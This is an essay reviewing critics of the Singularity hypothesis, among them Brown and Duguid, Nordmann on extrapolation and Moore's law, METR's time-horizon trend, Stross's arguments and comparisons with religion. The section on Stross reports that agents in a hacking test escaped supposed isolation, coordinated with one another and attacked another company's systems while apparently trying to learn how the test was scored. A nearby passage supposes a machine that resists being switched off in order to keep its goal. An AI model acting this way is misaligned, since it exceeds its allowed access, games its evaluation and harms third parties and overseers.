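In the longer reply, Brown and Duguid use Malthus as a warning against exaggeration. He assumed that population would double every 25 years while food supply grew by a fixed amount. Over two centuries, that would mean 256 times as many people and nine times as much food. World population grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. His pessimistic reasoning nevertheless provided a rationale for the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. Brown and Duguid fear that overestimating new threats could make civil liberties seem expendable in the same way.

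### Household reactors, power plants and home offices

Brown and Duguid's evidence begins with a 1940 forecast by R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, that a household supply of uranium-235 would heat and light homes. A nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power the family car, though most families would prefer to use their rocket. Langer expected this to produce a society without classes, cities or nations. Brown and Duguid report that as late as 1974, nuclear experts predicted some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century. By 2001 there were about 100. Brown and Duguid give no source for the 4,000 figure, but even a forecast of 1,000 would have been about ten times the actual number.

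They also point out that the number of self-employed Americans outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, which was the first five-year fall since 1960, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Forecasters had long expected the number to rise as people left their employers to work for themselves in "electronic cottages", and the Internet was supposed to speed this up.

Only some of these failures show that society can slow a technology down. In their first reply, Brown and Duguid credit protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbors of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl with slowing nuclear power "to a crawl". But engineers never managed to build a reactor the size of a typewriter, so protest wasn't needed to stop it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the first atomic bomb, wrote in 1945 that he didn't expect cars and airplanes to run on nuclear power. Brown and Duguid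 mention this in a footnote, but it suggests a good physicist could reject part of Langer's forecast on technical grounds.

The self-employment figure comes from a boom, when good jobs may have drawn people away from working for themselves regardless of the Internet's effect. The rise of home working in 2020 is better evidence for Brown and Duguid. The technology had been available for years before a pandemic and government orders sent millions of people home to work, most of them still employed by the same firms.

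The nuclear example also partly supports Joy. Protest and regulation slowed power plant construction, but governments continued to build weapons. Joy recounts that a 1946 plan for international control failed, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. Brown and Duguid point to institutions the atomic age produced, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but these did more to control civilian reactors than to stop the arms race, the part of the example closest to what Joy feared.

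### What happened to genetically modified crops

The reply's best example is biotechnology. In the late 1990s, genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable to both supporters and opponents. Then European groups put legal and regulatory obstacles in their way, Indian protesters attacked companies selling the seeds, and Monsanto suspended research on sterile seeds. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, but Brown and Duguid say dealing with contaminated crops was costing it hundreds of millions. They quote a disappointed supporter who told the *New York Times* in January 2001 that food biotech "is dead".

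Resistance did not stop the spread of genetically modified crops. *Pocket K No. 16* (2020), from ISAAA, an organization that favors the crops, gives the area planted worldwide as 39.9 million hectares in 1999 and 44.2 million in 2000. That increase of 4.3 million hectares was much smaller than the previous year's 12.1 million, so the resistance may have had an effect. But the area grew by another 8.4 million hectares in 2001, and AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025) puts it at 209.8 million in 2024, almost five times the area in 2000.

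The resistance had much more effect on where the crops grow. AgbioInvestor reports that Europe's area rose by only 179,000 hectares in 2024, or 37.2 percent. These figures imply a European total of about 660,000 hectares, or 0.3 percent of the world's. Developing countries overtook industrialized ones in 2012 and had 57 percent of the area in 2024, according to ISAAA's *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026). The crops are still far from universal, and Inf'OGM calculates that Brazil, the United States, Argentina and Canada grow 85.2 percent of the total, nearly all of it soybeans, corn, cotton and canola.

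It also affected who could afford to develop the crops. Mark Lynas, a campaigner who once destroyed field trials, later changed his mind. *Genetic Modification for Agriculture*, a review that supports the crops, cites him as saying that opponents didn't stop biotechnology, but that regulation had made it too expensive for all but the largest corporations. Golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A, is free to license. The Philippines approved it in 2021, but *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms* reports that the country's Court of Appeals ordered a halt in 2024. So the resistance held back a crop that Joy had thought was probably a good thing if people developed it with care, while the largest companies' soybeans spread across South America.

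Brown and Duguid were therefore right that the course of biotechnology depended on more than the technology. Europeans who didn't want the crops in their fields exercised agency and mostly kept them out. But moving a technology elsewhere does little about the dangers that worried Joy. Europe can do without modified soybeans while Brazil grows them, but an engineered plague released in one country could spread to every other. The crops are evidence against technological determinism, but they don't refute the inevitability claim, because other countries still grew them.

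### Self-replication and robots

Brown and Duguid argue that nothing replicates itself in isolation. Even an invasive seaweed spreading off France and California needed suitable water and an absence of predators. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and people can also organize against it, as they did with sanitary codes and disease tracking. Artificial replicators, they argue, would at first be weak and depend on special environments that people control. Their argument has held up well for nanotechnology, since nobody has built the general-purpose assembler that Joy thought likely by 2020.

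Brown and Duguid's reply is less reassuring about software. People have already built an environment in which programs can copy themselves, and they keep it running because so much depends on it. Brown and Duguid point out that users can disconnect from a network or shut their computers down. But in the passage that troubled Joy, people depend on the machines so heavily that neither is a realistic option.

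Brown and Duguid worried even less about robots. They expected software agents, or "bots", to complement people rather than compete with them, because bots were good at sorting data but bad at judgment. Robots could hardly converse or learn, and computer science was "almost as far as it ever was" from matching a five-year-old's common sense and command of language. At a robotics conference at MIT in 2000, experts gave the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings a zero on a scale of zero to five. Brown and Duguid thought robots' greatest handicap was having no social life, because people learn to speak and think by living among others. In their view, artificial life would remain a metaphor for society until robots could take part in debates, unions or committee meetings among themselves.

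### The forecast about language

Brown and Duguid also wrote that natural language processing (software that can handle ordinary human language) and strong artificial intelligence (a machine with general intelligence like a person's) were forever just around the next corner. At about the same time, in the exchange with Dertouzos, Kurzweil described talking with a German speaker through software that translated both sides of the conversation. Dertouzos answered that his own laboratory's systems worked only on restricted subjects such as the weather or airline bookings. He thought there was no basis for asserting either that machine intelligence would come or that it would not.

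OpenAI has since released ChatGPT, in November 2022, and it and later systems like it can converse on almost any subject, translate, and follow instructions in ordinary prose. People still dispute whether any machine has strong AI, partly because they disagree about what would count. But few would now say that computer science is almost as far from a child's command of language as it ever was. Dertouzos's refusal to predict either way has proved sounder than Brown and Duguid's confidence.

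Brown and Duguid made the mistake they had found in Joy when they saw that one technology had progressed slowly and assumed that it would continue to. They had themselves observed that explosive growth is rarely predicted, and gave the World Wide Web as an example. They were also wrong about why machines couldn't talk. Language is a social product, as they said, but programs learned it from enormous quantities of text written by people, without having any social life of their own.

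Brown and Duguid's argument that laws, customers and protests shape technology doesn't depend on whether machines can talk, and what happened to nuclear power plants and modified crops still supports it. The failed forecast weakens their case about AI more, because that case relied on the machines being incapable. They could name the boycotts, regulations and rejected shipments that had slowed modified crops, but almost nothing similar that would slow robots. They did ask who would be responsible when autonomous software causes harm, and more generally they called for "radically new institutions", like the associations and laws Americans created in the early twentieth century. The pauses of 2026 are better evidence that people can slow AI than anything they had in 2001. They also expected that containing the dangers would remain easier than causing a catastrophe "for a good while into the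 future", but for AI that expectation depended largely on the failed forecast.

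## Alfred Nordmann on extrapolation and Moore's law

Brown and Duguid wrongly assumed that slow progress in language software would continue. Believers in the Singularity usually make the opposite assumption, that fast progress will continue, and Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt Technical University in Germany, thought they had little reason to. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) accused them of sloppy reasoning, wishful thinking and irresponsibility. The article appeared in a special report on the Singularity in the June 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. MetaFilter's *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008) lists Vinge and the economist Robin Hanson among the report's other contributors.

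### Whether technology is speeding up

Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less technological progress than his parents or grandparents had. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, airplanes, nuclear power, plastics and antibiotics. In 1924 she became one of the first people in her neighborhood to own a car. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent during her life. His own lifetime had brought the information age and the birth-control pill, but the moon landings had led to little, and nanotechnology hadn't affected him.

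Nordmann is measuring changes in people's lives, while Kurzweil's curves measure the performance of machines, so they could both be right. Nordmann's list is also easy to dispute. One commenter on the essay began a similar list and changed his mind after writing down dozens of things that had spread since 1957, including medical scanners, satellite navigation and cash machines. Even the slowdown in child mortality depends on whether the decline is measured in percentages or in deaths per thousand. The American rate has fallen by roughly another three quarters since 1960, which is hardly a slowdown in percentage terms. But this later decline saved far fewer children per thousand, because far fewer were still dying.

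Believers also point to a chart of productivity that is nearly flat until about 1750 and then rises steeply. Nordmann attributes the rise to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labor, and distinguishes economic growth from technological progress. He doesn't estimate how much of the growth came from capitalism and how much from technology. The reader who listed the changes since 1957 also pointed out that a history of acceleration is only supporting evidence for the Singularity. Good's argument depends on a machine that can design a better one, and it would be unaffected even if the grandmother had seen more change than anyone before or since.

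### The brain-computer forecast

Nordmann also objects that believers apply the curve for computer chips to biology, medicine and the study of the mind. His best example is the brain-computer interface, which lets paralyzed people communicate by reading signals from the brain. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) quotes a forecast from the draft minutes of a workshop. According to the minutes, users could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 four years later, and "assuming a similar rate of progress", communication might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020.

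A twentyfold rise in four years is a doubling about every eleven months. Nordmann counts 40 bits as five letters, or roughly one word. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review, puts natural conversation at 160 words a minute, which is 7.3 doublings from one word a minute. At that pace, the devices should have matched speech by about 2013 and reached some 36,000 words a minute by 2020. Nordmann joked that the computer would eventually transmit our thoughts before we had them. Either the people at the workshop allowed for a considerable slowdown or none of them did this calculation.

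In 2020, the best published rate for typing through a brain-computer interface was 40 characters a minute, or about eight words, a twentieth of conversational speed. The user imagined moving a pointer to letters on a screen. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface creates text on screen by decoding brain signals* (2021) reports that a participant reached 90 characters a minute, still far slower than speech, by imagining writing the letters by hand. The researchers had submitted that result to a journal in July 2020, according to *High performance brain to text communication via handwriting* (2021), so the laboratory was already ahead of the published record.

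Research teams then moved on to attempted speech. When someone tries to say "p", the brain sends commands to the lips even if the lips can't move, and software can learn to recognize those commands. In 2023 two teams reported speeds of 78 and 62 words a minute. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that both systems got about a quarter of the words wrong, at least when the slower one used its full vocabulary of 125,000 words.

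The most impressive result so far comes from Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. A man paralyzed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute and rated 92 percent of his sentences as at least mostly correct. When the researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99 percent of the words right at about 31 words a minute and 96.5 percent at about 50 words a minute.

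Nordmann was right to distrust the date, but later evidence counts against one of his reasons. He thought the critical limit was the great concentration needed to send each bit, which made the procedure far more tedious than speech. The man in the 2026 study switched to mouthing words silently because he found it took less effort, and he could use the system for up to 19 hours at a stretch.

Another of Nordmann's reasons has held up better. He distinguished controlling a device by effort from transmitting a thought, and said that researchers knew too little about how thoughts relate to brain processes to transmit one. They made progress mostly by avoiding this problem, since decoding attempted mouth movements doesn't require an account of what a thought is. Systems can now decode some imagined speech, but *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports error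 rates of 26 to 54 percent with a large vocabulary. Imagined speech also consists of words, so decoding it is easier than reading a thought that nobody has put into words.

Speed rose from one word a minute in 2006 to 56 in 2026, doubling about every three and a half years. Progress came in jumps, as researchers changed what they asked people to imagine or attempt. Kurzweil would recognize the pattern of one method taking over from another, but progress didn't keep up the pace of the first four years.

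### From "if" to "then"

In the 2007 paper, Nordmann describes a pattern of argument that he calls "if and then". A writer begins with a technology that might be possible, moves to a consequence that demands attention now, and by the end of the sentence treats the technology as bound to arrive. One of his examples is about research on ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. But it is easy to move from there to the quite different claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

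The lab on a chip, a device that runs many tests on one drop of blood, is an example of this pattern. Visionaries applied Moore's law to it, assuming that the number of measurements would grow as the number of transistors had. Ethicists then worried that doctors would routinely tell patients about coming diseases that nobody could treat. Nordmann replied that doctors already had more data than they could put to good use. Interpreting the measurements would require great advances in pathology and physiology, which better chips would not provide.

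Nordmann thinks that debates about speculative futures waste ethical concern, which he calls "a scarce resource". While people argued about machines that read minds, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that changed patients' movements and moods at the flick of a switch. He criticizes opponents of these futures as well as supporters, because arguing about such futures lends them credibility.

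Nordmann contrasts this with climate change, where people first checked whether the warming trend was real and then looked for ways to slow or stop it. Nobody convened ethicists to discuss life under water. He argues that "if and then" reasoning lets people skip asking what keeps a trend going and whether to let it continue. He criticizes a *Guardian* article, headlined "There is no stop-button in the race of human re-engineering", for describing future technology as a force of nature instead of the result of investment and people's choices about what to adopt. Nordmann describes the discouragement effect more precisely than Sterling does in his complaint about laziness, but he has no measurements of it either.

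A defender of speculation can reply that an unlikely danger may still deserve attention. Suppose one danger has a 1 percent chance of doing 10,000 units of harm, while a present problem is certain to do 50. The expected harm from the unlikely danger is 100, so an hour's thought is better spent on it if the hour would reduce both harms by the same proportion. Nobody knows the probability of a truly speculative future, though, and anyone can raise its expected harm by imagining a worse disaster. But ruling out such a future also takes a judgment of probability, which people can hardly make without thinking about that future.

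Other philosophers have tried to say where speculation belongs. Grunwald, in *Explorative nanophilosophy*, accepts it if its practitioners are clear about what they can know and don't call it applied ethics. Seth Lazar, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, confines most such work to a "technological horizon", roughly the futures people can reliably foresee from present capabilities and institutions. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warn that demanding practical impact from all bioethics could restrict speculative work too much.

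Nordmann says that people can recognize a reasonable extrapolation without studying the future it describes, for example by checking whether it underlies research that someone is funding now. In 2007 he used Bostrom as an example of unreasonable speculation, for writing that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann accused him of treating uncertainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely, which the quoted passage doesn't quite do. Several of the world's largest companies are now paying for research aimed at building intelligent machines, so by Nordmann's own test the subject deserves ethical attention now.

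### Moore's law as a road map

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. Nordmann says Moore's law predicted the industry's development so well partly because "it has molded that development", since chip makers adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums to meet it.

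The road map was a document that the American chip makers' trade association began publishing in the 1990s. By the end of the decade, its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined the effort. The document listed, year by year, how small the features on a chip should be and what materials and equipment they would require. It marked a target in red if nobody yet knew how to meet it in manufacturing.

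A chip maker can't use a new machine for printing circuits until other suppliers have the right coatings and masks, and no supplier wants to pay for a generation of equipment that its customers aren't ready to use. A shared timetable solved this problem because companies that expected the same date could all invest for it. It also gave each chip maker reason to fear missing a date that its rivals might meet.

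The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a false rumor that it is failing and withdraw their money. Moore's forecast was more like a target than a rumor, since it wasn't false to begin with. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of technology, extended the idea to technical trends, arguing that they persist partly because engineers and firms believe they will and invest accordingly. The historian Cyrus Mody's *The Long Arm of Moore's Law* (2016) traces the semiconductor industry's influence on American universities, where the effort to keep the law going helped shape scientific research.

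Belief and money alone did not guarantee progress in computing. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz. It had a plan, ample funds and a determined rival, but the chips ran too hot, and in 2004 it cancelled a 4-gigahertz model. Transistors, however, kept shrinking because that was still physically possible.

Readers of the 2008 essay also objected that computing power had grown exponentially well before Moore's law. Kurzweil's plot starts with the machines of the 1890 census, and no industry road map coordinated the makers of relays and vacuum tubes. This is a good objection to the claim that planning explains the whole curve, but Nordmann claimed only that planning explains part of the law's success. The earlier machines also had sponsors, including governments at war.

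A believer might answer that growth sustained by spending still follows a curve. That is a fair basis for predicting how fast computers will be in five years, provided the spending continues. The cause matters more for predicting when the curve will end or whether anyone could change it. If the curve depends on budgets, people can cut them. Vinge's argument from competition would then apply to the budgets, since each firm may keep spending because it expects the others to.

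### METR's trend and the spending behind it

The trend line that people now most often extend comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. It tracks a system's "time horizon", the length of task the system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

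Starting from 320 minutes, a year of doubling every 89 days gives a horizon of about 92 hours, while a year at the slower rate gives about 19 hours. In March 2026 METR corrected its model, which reduced the figures for recent systems by up to 20 percent. In May it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so the forecast soon exceeds what METR can check.

Applying the curve to another field, as the workshop did, is also risky. METR's tasks come mostly from software work and are fairly easy to score. A system that can finish a day of programming may not be able to do a day of hospital work. And since the horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds 50 percent of the time, it doesn't show how long a task anyone can safely hand over. Still, the trend is supported by much more evidence than the brain-computer forecast, which rested on two figures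 four years apart.

Capital spending has grown quickly too. Using figures compiled by the *Financial Times*, Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year, up 77 percent from $410 billion. Not all of it is for AI. At the same growth rate, the four companies would be spending about $39 trillion a year by 2033, more than the entire American economy now produces. This growth therefore has to slow well before then. Progress in AI may slow with it, unless researchers find cheaper methods or AI systems take over enough of the research to make up the difference.

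AI companies share no timetable like the chip makers' road map, and METR measures systems after developers have built them. A published trend can still influence investment, because a company that expects its rivals' systems to improve every few months has reason to order more computers. Nobody has shown how much of the spending results from that expectation and how much from customer demand.

### How to tell a regularity from a spending plan

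A radioactive substance decays at the same rate regardless of spending, but Thorstad reports that firms had to keep adding researchers to maintain Moore's law. Progress that depends on effort can still follow a regular pattern. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building an airplane fell by a fixed percentage each time total production doubled. If x is the total number built, the cost is C = ax⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants.

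Wright's formula doesn't include time, but if production grows exponentially, so that x = eᵍᵗ, then C = ae⁻ᵇᵍᵗ, and cost falls exponentially over time, as in Moore's law. If manufacturers halve the growth rate g, cost falls half as fast. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared such formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's and Moore's predicted costs about equally well. Production had usually grown exponentially, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

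To separate them, researchers need cases in which effort changed for some outside reason. In the Second World War, for example, governments ordered airplanes and tanks whether or not they were getting cheaper. For AI, researchers could compare systems from different years that cost the same to train. If the newer systems have much longer time horizons, larger training budgets can't explain the difference, though the companies may also have hired more people to find better methods. If the newer systems don't, the trend depends mainly on rising budgets and will flatten when the companies stop raising them.

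## Charles Stross's three arguments and the charge of religion

Progress in AI may depend partly on what companies choose to pay for, and Charles Stross argued in June 2011 that they would not want the kind of machine Vinge had described. His blog post, *Three arguments against the singularity*, summed up his position as "Santa Claus doesn't exist." It drew attention because he had written *Accelerando*, which The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) had called "the quintessential novel of the Singularity genre". Readers of the novel kept emailing him on the assumption that he shared their belief in the Singularity, and he wanted to correct that impression.

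In the same year, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *There and Back Again* that 1980s science fiction had rejected the promise of immortality through technology. He argued that novels such as *Accelerando* were making that promise seem normal again and so encouraging people to believe in it. Stross's emails suggest that this was true of at least some readers.

Stross changed his position gradually. HiLobrow's *Hadron Age SF (42)* quotes an interview from the time of the novel's publication, in which he took mature nanotechnology by the late twenty-first century "as a given". By 2008 he was complaining, in an article that Canavan (2008) excerpts, that writers used the Singularity as "magic pixie dust that could do anything". In 2011 he wrote in the comments under his post that he wasn't convinced the Singularity would never happen, but was "deathly tired" of fans demanding to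 know when they could leave their bodies behind.

### A machine nobody would want

Stross first argues that human-equivalent AI is unlikely. He accepts Vinge's assumption that engineers would reach superhuman AI by way of human-equivalent AI. Human intelligence grew out of the human body, and evolution kept it because it helped primates survive. A company that wants a machine to do work has no use for much of what came with that intelligence, such as sleep, laziness, unstable moods and motivations of its own. Stross didn't want a self-driving car that argued about the destination or a robot housekeeper that watched sports all day.

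He also expected moral obstacles. If a program is conscious, switching it off might be murder, and breeding generations of programs towards consciousness might be genocide. Society could decide to restrict such research, as it restricts destructive research on human embryos. He liked a workaround suggested by Karl Schroeder, another science-fiction writer. Some people with neurological damage locate their sense of self in an outside object, so engineers might build a machine whose sense of self is centered on its owner. It would treat the owner's needs as its own and have no reason to make itself cleverer for other ends. Stross therefore predicted "increasingly solicitous machines", with the intelligence of a "serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

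Robin Hanson replied in *Stross on Singularity*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, calling Stross's post "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". Hanson himself had called an intelligence explosion unlikely in another post, which Stross had just recommended. But he thought most thoughtful believers would agree that programmers would make AI solicitous and leave out human failings. That has little bearing on when AI will appear, how fast it will improve, or how fast the economy will grow as a result.

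Other readers objected that Stross had shown only that people might not want a copy of a human mind, and that a machine could be intelligent without being one. It also wouldn't need to care about itself to be dangerous. A machine told to keep a hospital's power on has reason to avoid being switched off and to get better at engineering, because both help it keep the power on. One commenter on Stross's blog made a small-scale version of Vinge's argument from competition. He distrusted any argument that nobody will want to build something, because he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build such a machine tomorrow.

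Part of Stross's forecast came true. He said people wanted computers that understood ordinary language and could take hints, and chatbots now do both. But companies then built agents, which are given a goal and choose their own steps towards it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which investigated, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that some 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. They didn't need moods, laziness or a sense of self to do this. Stross thought disaster was a risk only if people harbored "self-destructive impulses", but the agents did this harm while trying to do well at a task OpenAI had set.

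His claim about demand has held up worst. The novelist Ramez Naam made a similar one in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, saying that few people had an incentive to work on strong AI. In September 2026 OpenAI repeated its aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would do the work that Good's argument requires. This aim shows that the lack of buyers Stross relied on won't prevent an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that one is coming, since OpenAI could fail to build the machine.

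The moral obstacles haven't stopped anyone either. Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, which rules out in advance the kind of rights Stross thought might become "huge show-stoppers".

Stross never says how unlikely he considers human-equivalent AI. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen says a reasonable person could put the probability of artificial intelligence anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. He thinks an estimate of 0.01 would require an insight into human thought that nobody yet has. Someone who put the chance at 0.2 could agree with Stross that such a machine is unlikely and still want laws ready for it.

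### Uploading and the simulation argument

Mind uploading means copying the structure of a brain into a computer that then runs it as a mind. Stross accepts that it may be possible, but his second argument is that religious people would fight it. In the comments he argues that if people have immortal souls, an upload is either a soulless imitation or a soul trapped in a box away from God. If the pattern of connections in the brain is all there is, the dead whose brains have rotted are gone. He says believers will not accept that about their families, and he predicted "a holy war to end holy wars".

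Several readers thought Stross underestimated how well religions adapt. A Christian commenter pointed out that theologians had long discussed intelligent beings without souls, including dwarfs and other mythical creatures. Another said that an omnipotent God could reach a soul in a box. The argument also depends on religious objectors being able to stop the technology everywhere, but a largely secular country might develop it.

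Stross's other doubts are more practical. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared an uploaded human among streamlined AIs to someone in a deep-sea diving suit "plodding along among a troupe of acrobatic dolphins". Stross suspected that the hardest part of uploading would be the body and its interactions with its surroundings, since human minds did not evolve to live without a body. Hanson agreed that unmodified uploads probably couldn't compete in the long run, but replied that this leaves open whether they would arrive before other powerful AI and, if they did, how long they would dominate.

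Very little has happened since to test any of this. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram would still have to be turned into a working mind. Companies have built today's AI systems without copying anyone's brain, so even a permanent ban on uploading would leave the main route to the Singularity open.

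Stross's third argument concerns Nick Bostrom's suggestion that we may be living in a simulation. Suppose advanced civilizations simulate their ancestors, and there are s simulated histories for every real one. If each history contains about the same number of people, the fraction of people who live in simulations is s/(s + 1). Stross suspects that anyone able to run such a simulation wouldn't be interested in ancestors as primitive as us. Hanson answers that a tiny fraction of a vast number of descendants could still run enough simulations. If a real history leads to a trillion descendants and one in a billion of them runs a single simulation, then s is 1,000 and 99.9 percent of people are in simulations.

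Stross is more convincing when he says that people inside a simulation could never disprove that they are in one. But a machine in our world might be able to design a better machine whether or not we live in a simulation. The simulation idea appears in his post mainly because the people who discussed the Singularity also discussed it, and because he thought it would make a good framework for "a postmodern high-tech religion".

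Stross doesn't rule out any of the three ideas, but he says they offer little guidance on how to live well, and that it is unwise to live as if they will come true in one's lifetime. This is sensible advice for someone who neglects their health because they expect to upload their mind, but it is less useful to a government.

### The rapture of the nerds

Stross had described the view he was disowning as belief in "the rapture of the nerds". Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture, Christ will lift living Christians to heaven before a period of disaster on Earth. The Los Angeles Review of Books credits Ken MacLeod with first making the comparison, in his novel *The Cassini Division*, and calls it "clearly dismissive and ironic". The science blogger Cosma Shalizi repeated it in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, a 1999 review of the novel.

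The phrase's origin is less certain than most accounts suggest. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion with Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, Stross recalled MacLeod saying he had picked it up elsewhere. By then Stross and Doctorow had used it as the title of a comic novel. Doctorow said the book showed "measured ambivalence" rather than contempt, and Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater".

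Believers disliked the comparison with religion. In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, the pseudonymous blogger Singularity Utopia (2011) answered that the Singularity was the opposite of religion because it required confidence in human skill instead of faith in supernatural powers. This fairly describes how believers justify their view, but it doesn't address whether they hope for the same things as Christians or expect them in the same way.

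### Fyodorov and the question of ancestry

A week after the three arguments, Stross posted about Nikolai Fyodorov (1829–1903), a Russian Orthodox librarian and teacher. In the extracts reprinted in Futurismic's *Singularity linkage*, Fyodorov holds that loving one's ancestors means grieving their deaths, and that this grief requires literally raising them from the dead. He wanted humanity to unite against death, make everyone immortal and resurrect all previous generations. People would then have to settle the oceans and space because the Earth would be overcrowded. Stross asked whether transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, was a secular theory or a "bizarre off-shoot of Russian Orthodox Christianity". According to Boing Boing (2011), he left readers to decide whether the answer should affect their view of transhumanism's validity.

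He didn't show that Fyodorov influenced anyone in California. The New Atlantis, a journal generally critical of transhumanism, accepted the likeness but was more cautious about claiming influence. Two groups of people who hate death could arrive at similar plans independently. The idea also wasn't simply a product of the Orthodox Church. The theologian Sergius Bulgakov criticized Fyodorov's technological resurrection as early as 1917, as Travis Dumsday describes in *Sergius Bulgakov's Critique of N. F. Fedorov's Technologized Resurrection*.

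Even if the Singularity hypothesis were proven to descend from religious ideas, that would not make it false. Johannes Kepler looked for order in the planets' orbits because he believed God had arranged them by geometry, and his laws of planetary motion are still good approximations. Commenters in *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, called the post guilt by association. One parodied it by arguing that the Enlightenment owed a debt to Martin Luther, that Luther was viciously antisemitic, and that admirers of the Enlightenment must therefore be antisemites.

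The origin of a belief can still affect how much weight someone's opinion deserves. A person who expects the Singularity because he has examined chip designs gives others some reason to expect it too, but one who expects it because he is afraid to die gives them very little. This justifies discounting his testimony, but not any arguments he makes, which still need an answer.

### Scholars of religion and the believers

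Geraci made the comparison in much more detail in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses describe people alienated in a world divided between good and evil, who await a new world and perfected bodies. He finds the same pattern in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil, in which people must escape the body and life in computers replaces heaven. God guarantees the outcome in the older texts, and evolution or accelerating technology does in the newer ones. Geraci also suggests that these promises help win prestige and money for robotics and AI research.

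The pattern fits Kurzweil much better than Good, in whose paper the outcome depends on whether the machine is docile. It also fits poorly in one respect, because many ancient apocalypses consoled people oppressed by an empire, whereas some of the modern prophets work for the world's richest companies.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion and AI, did fieldwork online and in person among transhumanists and groups preoccupied with superintelligence. *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019) contrasts the optimism she observed at a transhumanist event with despair on internet forums. Her work is better evidence about the discouragement effect than Sterling's complaint because she set out to observe what believers say and feel. It can't show how common either reaction is, or whether the story caused the despair or attracted people who were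 already anxious.

### Gebru and Torres on ideology

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former believer, are more concerned with what the belief leads people to build. Their 2024 paper applies the label TESCREAL to seven ideologies that they think overlap: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to AFP, they argue that this bundle is among the ideologies driving the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that it is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of one system meant to do everything.

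There is some direct evidence, which Fisher and Severini did not supply, that belief in the forecast affected investment. The founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, met an early backer, Peter Thiel, around the 2010 Singularity Summit. In 2023 Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in artificial general intelligence and helping DeepMind get funded. Belief accounts for early investment better than for the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have spent since, when customers and rivals also gave them reasons to invest.

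Yudkowsky is also an awkward case for the label, because he now wants governments to stop the race. If the bundle includes both people who build such machines and people who want them banned, membership doesn't predict what someone will do. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* asks whether the label tells us anything, and describes cosmism as nearly a synonym for extropianism, which would make the list partly repetitive. Gebru and Torres can reply that both camps believe such a machine is coming and matters more than almost anything else. They often do, but tracing that belief to eugenics adds no more to the case against it than tracing it to Fyodorov did.

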